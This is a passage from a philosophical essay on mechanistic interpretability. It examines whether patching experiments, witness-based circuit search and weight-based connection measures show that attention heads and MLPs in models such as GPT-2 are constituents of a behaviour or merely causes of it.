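The study again tests relevance, and containment can't explain the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. They are inside every forward pass, so they satisfy containment for each completion. They resemble the heartbeat in Krickel's objection, which a person needs to complete a word and to do almost everything else. But something useful for many tasks can still be a constituent, just as a singer's breathing can be part of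 many songs. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general-purpose parts that support many behaviours.

The comparison between the two columns bears indirectly on inclusion, because the researchers' choice of whole MLPs or neurons as nodes determines which regions can be candidates. A whole MLP may belong to a circuit because of a few of its neurons, just as a whole car is involved in a drive even though its ashtray isn't.

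### Stopping the backups

In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, patching one component at a time can wrongly rank backup heads as more important than the heads they replace. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers as a group, the score difference fell by only 0.14, but it fell by 0.74 when they patched the backup name movers.

The remedy is to hold some later components, called *witnesses*, at their values on the starting prompt so that they can't compensate for the patch. This is like stopping one kidney from compensating to find out what the other was doing. With the witnesses held fixed, the name movers' effect was 1.16 and the backups' was 0.60.

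Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads that have a large effect when patched together, since trying every combination would take too long. They tested it on fifteen combinations of model and task. One of their measures, *kill*, is the share of the behaviour that patching the circuit removes. Another, *net*, subtracts the average damage to other tasks. Both give extra weight to small circuits.

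| Method | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the advantage over patching heads separately was very small. Witnesses also didn't help consistently. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores. The reversal in the indirect-object circuit is therefore good evidence that interactions can hide a relevant head, but weaker evidence that witnesses improve the search for circuits in general.

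This work is also about which of the parts already inside are relevant. It uses the graph to identify the downstream components that could compensate. It can show that the name movers normally do more than their backups, but not whether the phenomenon is the whole completion or only the copying.

### Looking for organisation in the weights

*Mechanistic Validity*, a website about testing claims in interpretability, proposes how to get from causal relevance to constitution. Its page *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* distinguishes the "etiological" claim that certain components are causally relevant to the output from the "constitutive" claim that they produce the output because of how they are organised. Patching can establish the etiological claim. For the indirect-object circuit, establishing the constitutive claim means showing that the duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads,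 which feed the name movers.

The page recommends checking this organisation in the weights. Let O_A be the matrix with which head A writes to the residual stream, and Q_B the matrix with which head B reads the stream to form its queries. Then

connection from A to B = ‖O_A Q_B‖ / (‖O_A‖ · ‖Q_B‖)

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and A writes only to the first. If B's query depends only on the first number, the connection is 1. If it depends only on the second, the connection is 0. If it is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, the connection is 0.6.

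With real heads, the number is harder to interpret. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions. If A writes equally strongly in all 64 and B reads exactly those directions equally strongly, the formula gives only 8/(8 × 8) = 0.125. A researcher therefore has to compare a pair's value with the values for other pairs of heads. The formula can also give a high value for two heads in the same layer, which can't influence each other during a pass.

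Also, the formula can detect only connections that run through a head's queries. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers in this way. But the previous-token heads act on the induction heads through the induction heads' keys, and the duplicate-token heads act on the S-inhibition heads through the information that the S-inhibition heads copy. Testing those links would require replacing Q_B with other matrices.

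The page acknowledges that a connection in the weights doesn't show that the model uses it on any particular input. It also recommends testing whether each component performs the operation that the explanation assigns to it, such as whether a head responds only when two conditions both hold. This test doesn't show that the operation is necessary for the behaviour, so the page relies on disabling components to establish that.

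Even if all these tests succeed, they don't establish constitution in Harbecke's or Craver's sense. The steps from Anna's singing to the neighbour's knock are organised too, and one could check each link, but the singing is still only a cause of the knock. The organisation of a causal chain doesn't show which links lie inside the phenomenon. Likewise, the S-inhibition heads connect to the name movers through the same weights whether one wants to explain the whole completion or only the copying.

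The proposal is right that a constitutive explanation needs organisation, since a list of 26 heads wouldn't explain how the model finds "Mary". Weights can provide evidence about organisation that doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues say that a fuller test of their induction heads would include an analysis of the weights, which they left out for lack of time. But they had already worked out much of the organisation by path patching, so patching can provide evidence about organisation as well as show that a component matters.

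### Doing without constitutive claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: whether two things are associated, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different if something had changed. Disabling a circuit answers the second kind. It shows that the behaviour changes on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only place the mechanism could be. None of the three kinds is about whether one thing is part of another.

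*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also defines mechanistic explanation causally, requiring a continuous, step-by-step chain from a cause to the phenomenon. Taken literally, this definition puts the phenomenon at the end of the chain, so every head in the indirect-object circuit would be a cause of the phenomenon rather than a constituent of it.

Causal claims seem to be enough to predict what a model will do. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that works by detecting the repeated name should make more errors when both names occur twice. They tried passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and end with John giving milk to someone the model has to name. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences. When the middle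 sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit. Still, the prediction doesn't depend on where one draws the boundary of the completion.

Under the causal view, researchers lose a distinction they use when they call a head "part of" how a model completes a sentence. Keeping the distinction wouldn't require a new kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating and the interventions they have in mind. To call a head a constituent, a researcher would also have to specify which layers and token positions the phenomenon covers.
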